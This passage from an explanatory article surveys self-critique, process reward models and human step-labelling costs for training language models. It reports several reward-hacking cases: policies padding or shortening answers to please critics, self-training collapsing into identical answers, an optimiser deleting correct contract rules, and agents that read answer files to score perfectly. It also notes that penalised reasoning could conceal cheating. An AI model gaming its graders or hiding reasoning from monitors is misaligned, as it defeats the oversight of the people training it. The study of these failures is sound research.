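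What happens next depends on why the critic missed those 12. If it missed them by chance, it will catch most of their successors. But they may all contain a kind of flaw that it never catches. The middle column of the table shows a mixed case, in which four contain such a flaw and the critic missed the other eight by chance.

| Flawed share of kept solutions | All misses random | Four of the 12 never caught | All 12 never caught |
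|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 17.4% | 17.4% | 17.4% |
| Round 2 | 6.2% | 9.6% | 18.1% |
| Round 3 | 2.1% | 7.9% | 18.9% |
| Round 4 | 0.7% | 7.7% | 19.7% |

Each round multiplies the ratio of flawed to sound solutions by the ratio of their pass rates. If the critic misses flaws at random, this factor is 0.30/0.95, or about 0.32, and the flawed solutions soon disappear. If the critic never catches the remaining flaws, the factor is 1/0.95, or about 1.05, because the critic passes every flawed solution but rejects 5% of the sound ones. At that rate, the flawed share would exceed its original 40% in round 24. In the mixed case, the flawed share falls for four rounds and then rises.

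The critic's own verdicts would hide the problem, because the critic passes more solutions in the worse case. In round 2, it passes 84% of the solutions if its misses are random and 96% if it never catches the remaining flaws.

The mixed case is probably the most realistic, since repeated runs caught some but not all of the errors that Barkallah and colleagues' critics missed in a single run. But the calculation covers only selection. A real policy might stop producing a rare flaw that the critic misses, or start producing it on new kinds of problems. DeepSeek's second check of critiques does not catch flaws the critic misses.

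### Revision can raise the score without improving the work

The third problem can arise even without training. In self-refinement, one model writes a text, criticises it in a second role and then revises it, repeatedly. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 do this with 23 college application essays written by people, in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. In each of five rounds, the model acted as judge, scoring the essay from 1 to 10 and giving feedback, and then as author, rewriting it. Three human annotators scored each version with the same rubric, and no annotator saw more than one version from the same chain of revisions.

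With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose and then levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. The judge's scores and the human scores agreed on grammar and punctuation, which kept improving, but much less on depth, detail and style. GPT-4 also overrated its essays, though the human scores for later versions of those essays rose too.

A fresh copy of GPT-3.5, which was given each essay without the earlier conversation, gave scores close to those of the human annotators. The model could therefore judge the essays reasonably well, and the score inflation came from the conversation. The inflation was clear when the author and judge had the same number of earlier versions, and it was greater with three versions than with one. When they had different numbers, the gap between the judge's scores and the human annotators' scores was not statistically significant.

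These results and the experiments on the self-correction blind spot both support the usual practice of pasting a finished solution into a new prompt. They do not show that a fresh judge is safe as a training reward, because the model that wrote the essays never revised them to raise that judge's scores.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, ran ten rounds of self-refinement with six models. The tasks were translation, MATH problems and writing a text that had to include about 30 given concepts. They define self-bias as the score a model gives its own output minus the true score, averaged across outputs. To check this measure, a graduate student scored samples of three models' translations from Yoruba before and after the ten rounds. On a scale from −25 to 0, GPT-4 overrated its translations by 8.1 points at the start and 14.6 at the end. Gemini's bias grew from 9.6 to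 17.6. The student's scores showed no measurable improvement in the translations.

In one example, GPT-4 raised its score for a translation from −11 to a perfect 0 over two revisions, while the human score was −11 both before and after. The final version still described four rats, although the original sentence was about four-month-old mice.

Some of this growth follows from the procedure, which accepts a revision only if the model gives it a higher score. If a critic is right on average but its scores vary by chance, the procedure keeps the revisions that happen to score high and rejects the others, so the accepted score climbs even if no revision improves anything. Best-of-N selection has the same weakness, which gets worse as N grows.

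### When agreement is the only reward

Training can do more damage because the policy itself changes. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for agreeing with itself. The model wrote 32 responses to each problem, and the researchers treated the most common final answer as correct. Responses with that answer earned 1, and the rest earned 0. If 20 of the 32 responses to the shirt problem end in $68 instead of the correct $66, those 20 earn the reward and training reinforces the wrong tax rule.

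Although no critic reads the steps here, the experiment is a useful test of what happens when a policy learns from its own judgment for a long time. The researchers trained the model on three sets of problems and tested it on recent American competitions. With each training set, its peak accuracy was about twice that of the untrained model. On MATH problems and older AIME problems, this training did about as well as training on known answers.

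On DAPO, a set of about 17,400 competition problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. The peak was about 75% of the accuracy that training on known answers eventually reached. Longer training on MATH also ended in collapse. After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This earns the full reward because the reward is based on agreement among 32 answers to the same question.

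The self-assigned reward and the distance between the policy's probabilities and the original model's both jumped at about the time accuracy collapsed. A team can monitor both without an answer key. Shafayat and colleagues recommend using a small set of problems with known answers to choose when to stop training. One of the policies trained on uPRM's scores also needed early stopping.

### An optimiser that deleted correct rules

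In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, the exploit followed from the definition of the reward. An optimiser can also exploit other faults in a scoring system, including faults outside the judge. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running automated loops, mostly for contract review. One model rewrote an agent's instructions, another judged the agent's work, and the loop kept changes that raised the score. All the models came from one commercial family. The loops changed only the instructions and did not train any model.

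Known answers protect a self-critique loop only if they are correct. In one case, a data-processing bug had labelled an agreement as compliant although it lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly flagged the omission, but the judge followed the label and marked the agent wrong. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, which raised the score but made the agent worse. A better judge would not have helped, because the error was in the label the judge received.

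A second case did involve a weakness in the judge, which favoured explanations containing certain standard terms. The optimiser changed the instructions so that the agent surrounded every explanation with boilerplate containing those terms. The pass rate for the agent's reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects stayed the same.

These figures come from single runs of the author's own system, and most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases. They are better evidence that such failures happen than of how often they happen. Wahi also tried to repair a judge of code quality. Rewriting its instructions four times did not improve it, but making it give reasons before its score raised exact agreement with the reference scores from 42.6% to 51.9%. That comparison is partly circular, because a model had produced 39 of the 54 reference scores.

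### Why adding up step scores rewards padding

Step scores give a policy another way to earn undeserved reward. Reinforcement learning usually maximises the sum of rewards, so if every step scores between 0 and 1, each extra step raises the total, even if it only repeats the question. The table uses the PRM scores from the first shirt example and adds filler lines such as "The original price is $80", each with an assumed score of 0.99.

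| Response | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound solution (0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.96) | 3.86 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Solution with the tax error (0.98, 0.97, 0.10, 0.60) | 2.65 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| The same wrong solution plus two filler lines | 4.63 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| The opening step alone (0.98) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

With the sum, two useless lines lift the wrong solution above the sound one. The average is harder to exploit, but ten filler lines would still raise it from 0.66 to 0.90. The PURE method, from *Stop Summation* (2025), has the policy maximise the expected value of

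min(r₁, …, rₙ),

where r₁ to rₙ are the step scores. The worst step alone determines the value of the response, so no amount of padding can raise the wrong solution above 0.10.

PURE does not solve the problem shown in the last row. A response that stops after one safe step contains no bad step, so it scores higher than the complete sound solution. Qwen2.5-7B learned to produce such responses when trained with PURE on uPRM's scores. Taking the minimum also makes false alarms more damaging in long solutions, because a single one is enough to give the whole solution a low score. Gadetsky and colleagues write that researchers generally consider reward hacking inevitable when a PRM is the only source of reward.

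### What a closed loop can and cannot learn

Self-critique depends on the generation-verification gap, the difference between a model's ability to judge solutions and its ability to write them. One way to measure the gap is to subtract the accuracy of all the solutions the model wrote from the accuracy of those it keeps after critiquing them. In the illustrative example, 60% of the original solutions are correct, compared with 82.6% of those the model keeps, so the gap is 22.6 points.

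In the next round, the gap shrinks to 11.2 points if the critic's misses are random. If the critic never catches the remaining flaws, the gap falls to −0.7 points and further filtering does harm. A gap measured before training is therefore a poor guide to later rounds. For the policy that Shafayat and colleagues trained, the gap was zero once all 32 responses agreed, because the majority answer was then no better than any single answer.

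*Mind the Gap* (2024) measured relative gaps for Qwen-1.5 models on GSM8K's grade-school math problems. When the models gave a multiple-choice verdict, the gap was −1.6% at 0.5 billion parameters, 7.5% at 7 billion, −6.1% at 14 billion and 4.6% at 72 billion. When they reasoned in writing and then gave a score, it was about zero for the smallest model and between 1% and 2.5% for the rest. Larger models are therefore not always better judges of their own work, and whether filtering helps at all can depend on the form of the verdict.

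Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) argue in *Survival is the Only Reward* that self-training cannot work without an outside criterion, because a model training on its own output has no internal way to tell good data from bad. They do not think adding a second model as a checker would solve this, because the two models tend to cooperate tacitly.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* argues that a monitor that reads only a system's own record must give the same result for two cases with identical records, even if one is good and the other bad. Li, Liu and colleagues give the example of an invented reference in a scientific paper, which can look just like a real one and can be told apart from it only by searching the literature.

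That argument is sound, but how much it rules out depends on the task. The shirt question contains everything needed to find the tax error. A model that first wrote $8 can reread the question, calculate 10% of $60 and get $6. But if the question gave the wrong tax rate for that shop, rereading it would not reveal the mistake.

A closed loop cannot supply facts that are in neither the model nor the problem, but it can improve the policy. The model in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* doubled its accuracy without training on known answers, before it collapsed. Process-based self-rewarding added between four and five points after the model had trained on its starting data. In both cases, training probably made the model more consistent at things it could already do some of the time. These gains stop when the model's judgments are no better than its solutions.

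Dodgson and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on its own successful attempts to write programs that free storage space on simulated computers. They used the environment to determine which attempts succeeded. In separate tests of one version, the space gained per run rose from about 5.2 to 25.6 gigabytes over twelve rounds of training, and almost two thirds of the increase came after the first round. Measured results can evidently support many rounds of self-training. But all three versions used this check, so the experiment does not show that training without it would have failed.

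### Known answers, fixed rules and frozen critics

Known answers help with errors that the model and critic both miss, and with models exploiting the critic's preferences, because they do not depend on the critic's judgment. They can also reveal cheating without serving as the reward. In Wahi's contract tests, one faulty case required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no honest analysis would do. Some agents passed it because they had found files containing the expected answers. Those agents scored 47 out of 47, while an agent with the same instructions but no file access scored 68.1%. Wahi now deliberately includes impossible cases and investigates any perfect score.

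In the later system, fixed rules can also overrule the judge, for example by rejecting a change that lowers the measured pass rate. Over about 50 iterations, these rules blocked or reversed 13 changes. The rules cannot test whether an argument is sound, but the argument's wording cannot affect their result.

Another option is to freeze the critic, which stops it from drifting along with the policy but gives the policy a fixed target to exploit. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B in *Unlocking the Critic*. They first trained a policy and a critic together, using about 560,000 solutions checked against known answers. The critic started from the same parameters as the policy and learned to predict whether a solution would succeed. They then froze the critic and used its score for the whole solution as the only reward.

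Training on the raw score failed quickly because the critic gave longer solutions lower scores, even when they answered the same problem with the same result. The policy therefore shortened its responses by 73% within 100 steps. Correcting the score for length helped temporarily, and in one run accuracy on AIME 2026 reached 29.2%, compared with a peak of 25.0% for training on known answers. But accuracy later declined in every run with the corrected score, as the policy exploited the remaining bias.

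Turning the corrected score into a simple pass or fail prevented the decline. Once a solution passes, a higher score brings no extra reward, which weakens the incentive to fit the critic's preferences. Three runs stayed stable for 310 to 378 steps. After 300 steps, the checkpoint that the researchers tested in full averaged 41.1% on four tests, compared with 41.8% for training on known answers. Both started from 40.0% and improved little, so the result is better evidence that training was stable than that the two methods learn equally well.

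Over 310 steps, the frozen critic did not get significantly worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones, but it did much worse on unfamiliar material. When the researchers cut responses off at 1,024 tokens, fewer than 1% finished, and only 21% of the responses that earned the reward were right. A critic that retrains alongside the policy could adapt to such changes, but it needs new outside labels. If it learns from an earlier version's judgments, it will also learn to miss the same flaws.

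### A jury of different models

Critics from other model families can catch errors that a model misses in its own work, if they make different mistakes. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured the correlation between errors on the same problems, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they always coincide. The correlation averaged 0.68 for repeated answers by one model, 0.52 for models of the same family and 0.47 for models from different families. Changing families reduced the correlation, but the errors remained far from independent.

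Each juror in this study solves the problem alone, without critiquing anyone's steps, and the jury then picks the candidate solution whose final answer has the most support. On 674 problems from OlympiadBench, with 12 candidates per problem from Qwen3-235B, the jury chose a correct answer 72.6% of the time. A majority vote among the candidates was correct 65.4% of the time, and Qwen3-235B reached 62.2% when it scored its own candidates. At least one candidate was correct for 79.1% of the problems.

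When every juror gives the same wrong answer, their agreement provides no warning. Liu describes this as almost absent in mathematics and more common in science, but the results don't clearly fit that description. It happened on 4.0% of the OlympiadBench problems and 3.0% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA. Liu read the six GPQA cases and found that two of the answers were correct but in an unexpected format. In another, all four models gave an energy per mole, while the answer key used energy per gram.

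Voting would probably help less when critics judge steps than when models choose a final answer. Wrong final answers can be spread across many values, so the right answer can win with only a few votes, but critics can only judge a step correct or incorrect, so all those that miss an error give the same wrong verdict.

Suppose four critics each miss 30% of wrong steps, and a step is rejected if any of them objects. If their errors were independent, all four would miss the same wrong step only 0.8% of the time. Liu's formula for correlated errors gives rough estimates of 11% for critics from different model families, using the cross-family correlation of 0.47, and 18% for four readings by one model. These estimates assume that verdicts on steps are as strongly correlated as final answers, which Liu did not test.

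Liu also used a jury to choose training data. Small models wrote solutions to 6,000 grade-school problems and trained on those that matched a target answer. The table shows the change in accuracy on MATH problems, in percentage points.

| Source of the target answer | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own majority vote | +1.5 | +9.0 |
| Three models from other families | +4.5 | +8.5 |
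| Known answers | +5.5 | +10.5 |

The jury helped the smaller model more than its own vote did, but the larger model did equally well without the jury. Two of the three jurors had 7 billion parameters and specialised in mathematics, so the smaller model may simply have learned from better models. Liu trained each version only once and doesn't estimate how much the results would vary between runs. The jury's three-point advantage for the smaller model amounts to 15 problems on a 500-problem test.

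### Private reasoning

Many models write private reasoning before they submit a solution. A critic could catch errors earlier by labeling the steps of that reasoning too. But some developers hide it from graders, because rewarding a model based on its reasoning teaches it to write reasoning that graders like. The reasoning then becomes a less reliable guide to how the model reached its answer.

In Wahi's tests, one of the agents that found the answer files noted in its recorded reasoning that the file specified the expected text, and added, "We will output this exact string." This made the cheating easy to recognise. If a grader had penalised that sentence during training, the policy might have learned to omit it and keep cheating.

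Developers can still apply process supervision to the steps of the submitted solution and keep the private reasoning for monitoring. However, the grader will then miss any error that appears only in the private reasoning. The separation may also be incomplete. The same parameters produce both texts, so a habit that training rewards in the solution, such as claiming to have checked carefully, could spread to the reasoning.

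## How much does self-critique save, and how many human labels are still needed?

People can catch errors that every model in a jury misses, but their labels are usually the most expensive check. To compare the costs, suppose a team wants to label each step in 10,000 ten-step solutions, or 100,000 steps in all.

### What 100,000 step labels cost

The annotators of *Hard2Verify* took an average of 90 minutes to grade an olympiad solution and 63 minutes to review it. For 200 solutions, that comes to 510 hours, or about 16 minutes per step. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take about 27,000 hours, or more than 13 years of full-time work for one person.

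This figure is at the high end of the range because the annotators were experts checking difficult proofs. A step like "The discount is $20" takes a few seconds to check and needs no expertise. If the average step took one minute, the same job would take about 1,700 hours.

A critic's cost depends on how much it writes. The critics trained in *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) typically write 1,000 to 5,000 tokens about a solution. The table uses 5,000 tokens per solution, with assumed prices of $50 an hour for people and $10 per million tokens for models.

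| Source of the labels | Work for 10,000 solutions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Experts at the *Hard2Verify* rate | 27,000 hours | $1,350,000 |
| People at one minute per step | 1,700 hours | $83,000 |
| A critic, one critique per solution | 50 million tokens | $500 |
| A critic, 64 critiques per solution | 3.2 billion tokens | $32,000 |
| Monte Carlo labels | 28 to 216 million tokens | $280 to $2,160 |

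One critique costs half a cent per step, as much as about a third of a second of a person's time. Running 64 critiques, as DeepSeek did in its search for olympiad proofs, costs 32 cents per step, or 23 seconds of a person's time. A quick human labeller could therefore be cheaper than 64 critiques on easy steps. Critiques of hard proofs can also be much longer than 5,000 tokens. *Hard2Verify* let its critics write up to 32,000 tokens, and at that length 64 critiques of every solution would cost about $205,000.

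The Monte Carlo figures come from *AutoPSV* (Lu, Dou and colleagues, 2024). Labelling one solution took an average of 2,808 tokens for grade-school problems and 21,626 for MATH problems, counting both input and output. Those solutions had about 4.5 and 16 steps respectively, so a ten-step solution should fall in between. The counts correspond to about five full-length passes per step, so a solution with twice as many steps and twice as many tokens would take four times as many tokens to label.

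Lu and colleagues propose a method that needs less compute. They train a model on known answers to predict, after each step, the chance that the solution will reach the correct answer. If the prediction falls by half or more from one step to the next, they mark the new step and everything after it as incorrect. In the shirt solution, a fall from 0.90 after step 2 to 0.30 after step 3 would make step 3 the first error. The model reads each solution once, so labelling takes an average of 127 tokens for grade-school problems and 273 for MATH.

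That apparent saving of more than 95% leaves out the tokens generated to train the predictor. The researchers sampled 100 solutions to each of the 7,473 GSM8K training problems, which at the average length is about 94 million tokens. Monte Carlo labels for the roughly 75,000 GSM8K solutions in their compute comparison would take about 210 million tokens. With the predictor's training included, the saving on that set is closer to half, though it grows if the team reuses the predictor. Verifiers trained on the two kinds of labels scored within 1.2 percentage points of each other at choosing among five solutions. Like the best-of-8 results, this is weak evidence about which labels locate errors better.

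Training a critic adds little to these costs. Training uPRM took 44 processor-hours, ten more than a PRM trained on human labels with the same data and architecture. At an assumed $4 per processor-hour, that costs $176 instead of $136. Gadetsky and colleagues note that the extra cost arises only once, because the finished PRM judges each solution separately.

### What the token bill leaves out

People still have to decide what counts as an error. Before the main work on *Hard2Verify*, the researchers labelled three solutions themselves, discussed them with the annotators and revised the instructions over several rounds. The final rules cover cases such as a proof containing the line "Case 2 follows by a similar argument", which annotators may accept only after checking that the argument applies to Case 2. A critic needs a similar rubric, and DeepSeek's verifier also had to be trained on expert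 scores.

The effect of undetected errors is harder to estimate. On *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5-Mini missed 33% of the incorrect steps and wrongly flagged 5% of the correct ones. Suppose a critic has a miss rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 10% of the team's 100,000 steps are incorrect. The critic will pass 3,000 incorrect steps and flag 4,500 correct ones. Its labels will be 92.5% accurate, compared with 90% if it approved every step.

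The critic raises 11,500 objections, of which 39% are false. People could check them all in about 3,100 hours at the *Hard2Verify* rate, which would remove the false alarms. But the 3,000 errors the critic missed would remain among the 88,500 steps it passed.

### How large an audit has to be

Checking only the flagged steps reveals nothing about the miss rate. For that, people have to label a random sample of steps without seeing the critic's verdicts, and then count how many of the incorrect ones it passed. The usual formula for the number of incorrect steps they need is

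n = 1.96² × m × (1 − m) / d²,

where m is the expected miss rate and d is the margin of error at 95% confidence. For a miss rate near 30% and a margin of 5 percentage points, n is 323. Since only one step in ten is incorrect, the auditors must label about 3,230 steps to find that many. The same sample contains about 2,900 correct steps, enough to measure a false-alarm rate of 5% to within 0.8 points.

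The audit requires only 3% of the labels, but at the *Hard2Verify* rate it would take about 870 hours and cost $43,000. Even at one minute per step, it would cost $2,700, five times as much as the critiques it checks. A policy's errors change during training, so a team that trains in several rounds would need to repeat at least part of the audit.

The sample may also need to be larger than the formula suggests. To judge the last step of a solution, an auditor has to read the whole solution, so it makes sense to label all its steps. But a critic that misses one error will often miss the steps that depend on it. If the correlation between such misses is ρ, then k incorrect steps from one solution are worth only

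k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With four incorrect steps per flawed solution and a correlation of 0.5, the four are worth 1.6. The audit then needs about 810 incorrect steps instead of 323, and about 8,100 labels in all.

Auditors make mistakes too, and these matter most when the critic makes the same ones. Suppose the sample contains 100 incorrect steps, of which the critic misses 30, the auditors miss 20, and both miss 15. The auditors will find 80 incorrect steps, 15 of which the critic passed, so they will report a miss rate of 19% when the true rate is 30%. The most persuasive errors are the most likely to escape both, so part of the budget should go to a second reading of steps that both the critic and the auditors have passed.

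### Known error rates can correct a count

Once a team knows a critic's error rates, it can estimate how many steps are really incorrect without labelling any more of them:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate).

If the critic flags 12% of steps, misses 30% of the incorrect ones, and wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones, the true share of incorrect steps is (0.12 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.30 − 0.05), or about 10.8%. In this example, the false-alarm rate must be measured more precisely than the miss rate. A false-alarm rate of 4% or 6% would change the estimate to 12.1% or 9.4%, while a miss rate of 25% or 35% would change it only to 10.0% or 11.7%.

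The correction becomes unstable when the critic is weak. On *Hard2Verify*, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct has a miss rate of 89.9% and a false-alarm rate of 1.6%, which makes the correction's denominator only about 0.085. A change of one percentage point in the flagged share would move the estimate by almost 12 percentage points.

A corrected count can show whether one version of a policy makes fewer errors than another, as long as the critic's error rates are the same for both. It cannot repair training data, because it does not identify which labels are wrong.

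### Sending disagreements to people

A team can correct individual labels by running two critics and asking people to judge the steps where the critics disagree. DeepSeek's labelling rule had a similar option for undecided proofs. Using two critics is less effective if they make the same mistakes.

The table continues the 100,000-step example, with two critics that each have a 30% miss rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. It assumes people settle every disagreement correctly. The right-hand column uses a correlation of 0.5, close to the 0.47 that Liu measured between the final answers of models from different families.

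| | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps on which the critics disagree | 12,750 | 6,375 |
| Incorrect steps that both pass | 900 | 1,950 |
| Correct steps that both flag | 225 | about 2,360 |
| Wrong labels that remain | 1,125 | about 4,310 |

When the critics' errors are correlated, people have half as many steps to read, but almost four times as many wrong labels remain. A low disagreement rate may therefore mean only that the critics are too alike, and the team needs an audit to find out.

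If the team adds the audit of 3,230 random steps, people label between 9,400 and 15,600 steps in total, or 9% to 16% of the full set. At one minute per step, this labelling would cost roughly $8,000 to $13,000, compared with $1,000 for the two critics. At the *Hard2Verify* rate, it would cost at least $125,000. Human work still makes up nearly all of the cost, but the total is far less than the cost of labelling every step.

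### ThinkPRM uses human labels as a filter

Human labels can also help train the critic. In ThinkPRM, Khalifa and colleagues used about 8,000 of PRM800K's step labels, roughly 1% of the dataset. They prompted QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, to critique solutions from PRM800K. They kept a critique only if its verdict on every step matched the human label, it followed the required format, and it stayed below a length limit. They stopped once they had 1,000 critiques, which they used to train QwQ-32B-Preview itself and three other models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Only QwQ-32B-Preview was therefore learning from its own critiques.

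The researchers also trained ordinary score-only PRMs on all 712,000 labels in their copy of PRM800K. On the two hardest parts of ProcessBench, the 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM scored up to 8 points higher than a PRM built on the same base model. At one minute per label, 8,000 labels would take about 130 hours and 712,000 about 11,900.

This does not make one human label as useful as ninety, because the base models were already reasoning models and much of what they learned was how to deliver a verdict. Before training, they often tried to solve the problem instead of checking the solution, repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens, or gave no verdict that a program could read. For the 14-billion-parameter model, accurate critiques were mostly shorter than 3,000 tokens, while inaccurate ones were most often 7,000 to 8,000 tokens long. The smallest model gained more than 70 points,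 which was possible only because it started close to zero. A thousand examples can correct habits like these but are unlikely to teach much new mathematics.

The human labels served only to reject bad critiques. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that Monte Carlo labels could do the same job, and TIPS later trained strong critics using only known outcomes. Even 8,000 human labels may therefore be more than a team needs when answers are known. Human labels are more useful for proofs and other work that has no answer key.

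ThinkPRM also moves some of the cost from training to use. A PRM that outputs only scores reads a solution once, while ThinkPRM writes up to 5,000 tokens about it. If a policy produces a million solutions during reinforcement learning, judging them could take 5 billion tokens, or $50,000 at the price assumed above. A team that ran a small critic on its own processors would pay much less, but its cost would still rise with the number of solutions judged.

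### Labelling every tenth step

On long solutions, people could label only some of the steps. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, works out how far apart the labels can be. The paper treats a solution as a chain of H steps and compares two cases that differ only in whether step t is sound. Later steps may repair the error or lead to the same result by another route, so each one blurs the difference and preserves at most a fraction η of it. To tell the two cases apart from final results alone, a learner needs at least

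n = (1 − ε)² / (η^(H − t) × Δ²)

solutions. Here Δ² measures how different the cases are immediately after step t, and ε is the highest acceptable sum of the miss and false-alarm rates. The number grows exponentially with the distance from the step to the end.

A human label partway through a solution shortens that distance, because the learner only has to connect the step with the next label. If every step blurs the signal equally, it is best to space the labels evenly. With m labels, the longest gap is then H / (m + 1), rounded up. The total work is the number of solutions times the work of checking each one, including its m labels.

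The table applies these formulas to a 100-step solution with η = 0.9, Δ² = 0.1 and ε = 0.1. It assumes that checking a final answer costs one cent and a human label costs $10.

| Human labels per solution | Longest gap | Solutions needed | Minimum cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 steps | 305,000 | $3,050 |
| 1 | 50 steps | 1,572 | $15,700 |
| 4 | 20 steps | 67 | $2,700 |
| 9 | 10 steps | 24 | $2,200 |
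| 99 | 1 step | 9 | $8,900 |

Labelling every tenth step is the cheapest of these options and costs about a quarter as much as labelling every step. A single label in the middle is the worst choice because it makes each solution a thousand times more expensive to check and still leaves long gaps. If some steps blur the signal more than others, Emadi recommends placing each label as far along as the number of available solutions allows, which puts more labels where the signal fades fastest.

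The saving in hours would be smaller than the saving in labels, because a labeller must read all the earlier steps to label a later one. A label on step 10 helps with steps 1 to 9 only if it reflects whether they were sound. In the shirt solution, passing step 4 because its addition is right gives no information about the tax error in step 3. The labeller therefore has to fail any step that depends on an earlier error, as in *Hard2Verify*.

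These are minimum requirements from a simplified model, and Emadi did not train a language model on labels at intervals. In an artificial chain of 20 steps with three labels, spacing the labels evenly gave a worst-case error 40% to 47% lower than the other layouts. The theory also implies that the number of labels per solution must grow almost in proportion to the solution's length H, at least as fast as H / log H, to keep the number of solutions needed from growing exponentially. Longer reasoning would therefore need more step labels, whether people or critics supply them.

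Emadi uses the same correlation formula as in the audit to argue that sampling more continuations from the same step is a poor substitute for a label. In a test with a language model on GSM8K, the correlation between outcomes was about 0.49. By that formula, even a very large number of continuations gives only as much information as about 2.2 independent ones. But separately sampled continuations of a given step are independent. The measured correlation probably reflects differences between problems. If so, it does not limit how precisely Monte Carlo sampling can estimate the success rate from that step.

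### Critics that help people label

A critic can also make each hour of human work more productive. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested this at OpenAI on summaries instead of mathematics. They trained a model both to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries, including its own, which is self-critique in the strictest sense. Labellers were asked to find as many faults as they could, and half of the time they saw eight critiques by the model, which they could adopt or edit.

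With this help, labellers criticised 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without it. Some of the summaries may have had no real flaw, so part of the increase could come from labellers accepting bad critiques. A better test used summaries that people had written with a deliberately hidden flaw. Labellers found the flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. The writers of these summaries judged a similar share of the labellers' criticisms to be valid (71% with help and 73% without it), but the number of valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with help.

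The model's critiques helped labellers find more errors per hour but did not appreciably change how long the work took, since Saunders and colleagues had asked labellers to take as long as they needed. Even with the critiques, labellers missed more than half of the hidden flaws. Training the model also required tens of thousands of examples written or judged by people.

Labellers edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted, so they may have stopped looking for faults on their own. There is weak evidence that they had not. With help, they found slightly more valid faults that the writers had not planned (0.24 per summary instead of 0.18), but the difference is within the margin of error.

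The paper also compares how well the model recognises a flawed answer with how well it explains the flaw. The model was often better at recognising flaws, and there was no clear sign that this gap shrinks in larger models. A labeller who sees only written critiques may therefore miss a flaw that the model could have flagged with a score. For step labels, it would make sense to show labellers both the critique and the score, and to send them low-scoring steps even when the critique lists no flaws.

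Auditors should not see the critic's feedback. If they assume a step is sound because the critic didn't flag it, they will overlook the errors the critic missed, and its measured miss rate will fall towards zero while the true rate stays at 30%.

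## Does it work outside mathematics?

People usually agree on what makes a step in a calculation wrong. They first have to agree on what a good step is when the step is a web search, a message to a customer or a paragraph of advice.

### A search that two labellers mark differently

Suppose a user asks an agent whether the city museum is open next Monday.

| Step | What the agent does | Labeller A | Labeller B |
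|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the page of a museum with the same name in another city. | incorrect | incorrect |
| 2 | Notices the address and opens the right page, which says "closed on Mondays". | correct | correct |
| 3 | Searches the news for a special opening and finds none. | correct | neutral |
| 4 | Answers that the museum is closed. | correct | correct |

Labeller A passes step 3 because museums sometimes open on public holidays, so the check was prudent. Labeller B marks it neutral because the agent already had the answer and learned nothing from the search. If the search had found a special opening, both would have called it the most useful of the four steps. The label depends partly on what the search returned, which the agent could not know in advance.

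In step 2, the agent also repairs its own mistake from step 1. A labeller who stops at the first error, as many did for PRM800K, would leave everything after step 1 unlabelled. The agent could have taken other good routes, such as checking the museum's calendar, so a labeller cannot simply compare its steps with one reference solution. An agent cannot repair some mistakes, such as sending a private file to the wrong person.

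### ToolComp corrects each error before the agent continues

Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025), at the data company Scale AI, avoided the problem of later repairs by fixing each mistake as soon as it occurred. For *ToolComp*, they collected 485 tasks that require several tools, such as web search, a calculator and Python. A language model proposed a plan and then one step at a time. An annotator marked each step and rewrote any incorrect one before the model went on, so every new step followed only correct ones. This produced 1,731 step labels. Annotators marked a step as correct if it was a reasonable action towards the answer, so both labellers would probably pass the museum search under this rule.

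Nath and colleagues then showed 16 models a faulty step and its human correction and asked which was better. Guessing would score 50%. The models averaged 67.5%, with o1-preview at 80.2%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 66.5% and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 57.6%. The models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better. But the task is easier than ordinary step labelling, because the judge knows that the two steps differ in quality.

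The team also compared process and outcome supervision by training a PRM and an outcome reward model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model that wrote the solutions. GPT-4o supplied the training labels, so each reward model started as a copy of the policy but learned from a stronger model. When choosing among 30 attempts at a task, the PRM chose correctly 42.7% of the time and the outcome model 23.9%. With attempts from a fine-tuned version of the policy, the PRM reached 60.3%, about 11 points ahead of the outcome model.

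The PRM has that lead only when attempts are ranked by their highest step score, which gave 60.3%. The average gave 25.7%, the lowest score 23.7% and the product 23.1%, all far below the outcome model. The highest score is a poor choice in mathematics, but it can work for an agent because an agent can recover from an error. If a PRM gives the four museum steps 0.10, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, their product is 0.07. An agent that opens the right page and then stops without answering might get 0.90 for its only step. Ranking by product would put the unfinished attempt first, while ranking by highest score would put the attempt that answers the question first, with 0.95 against 0.90.

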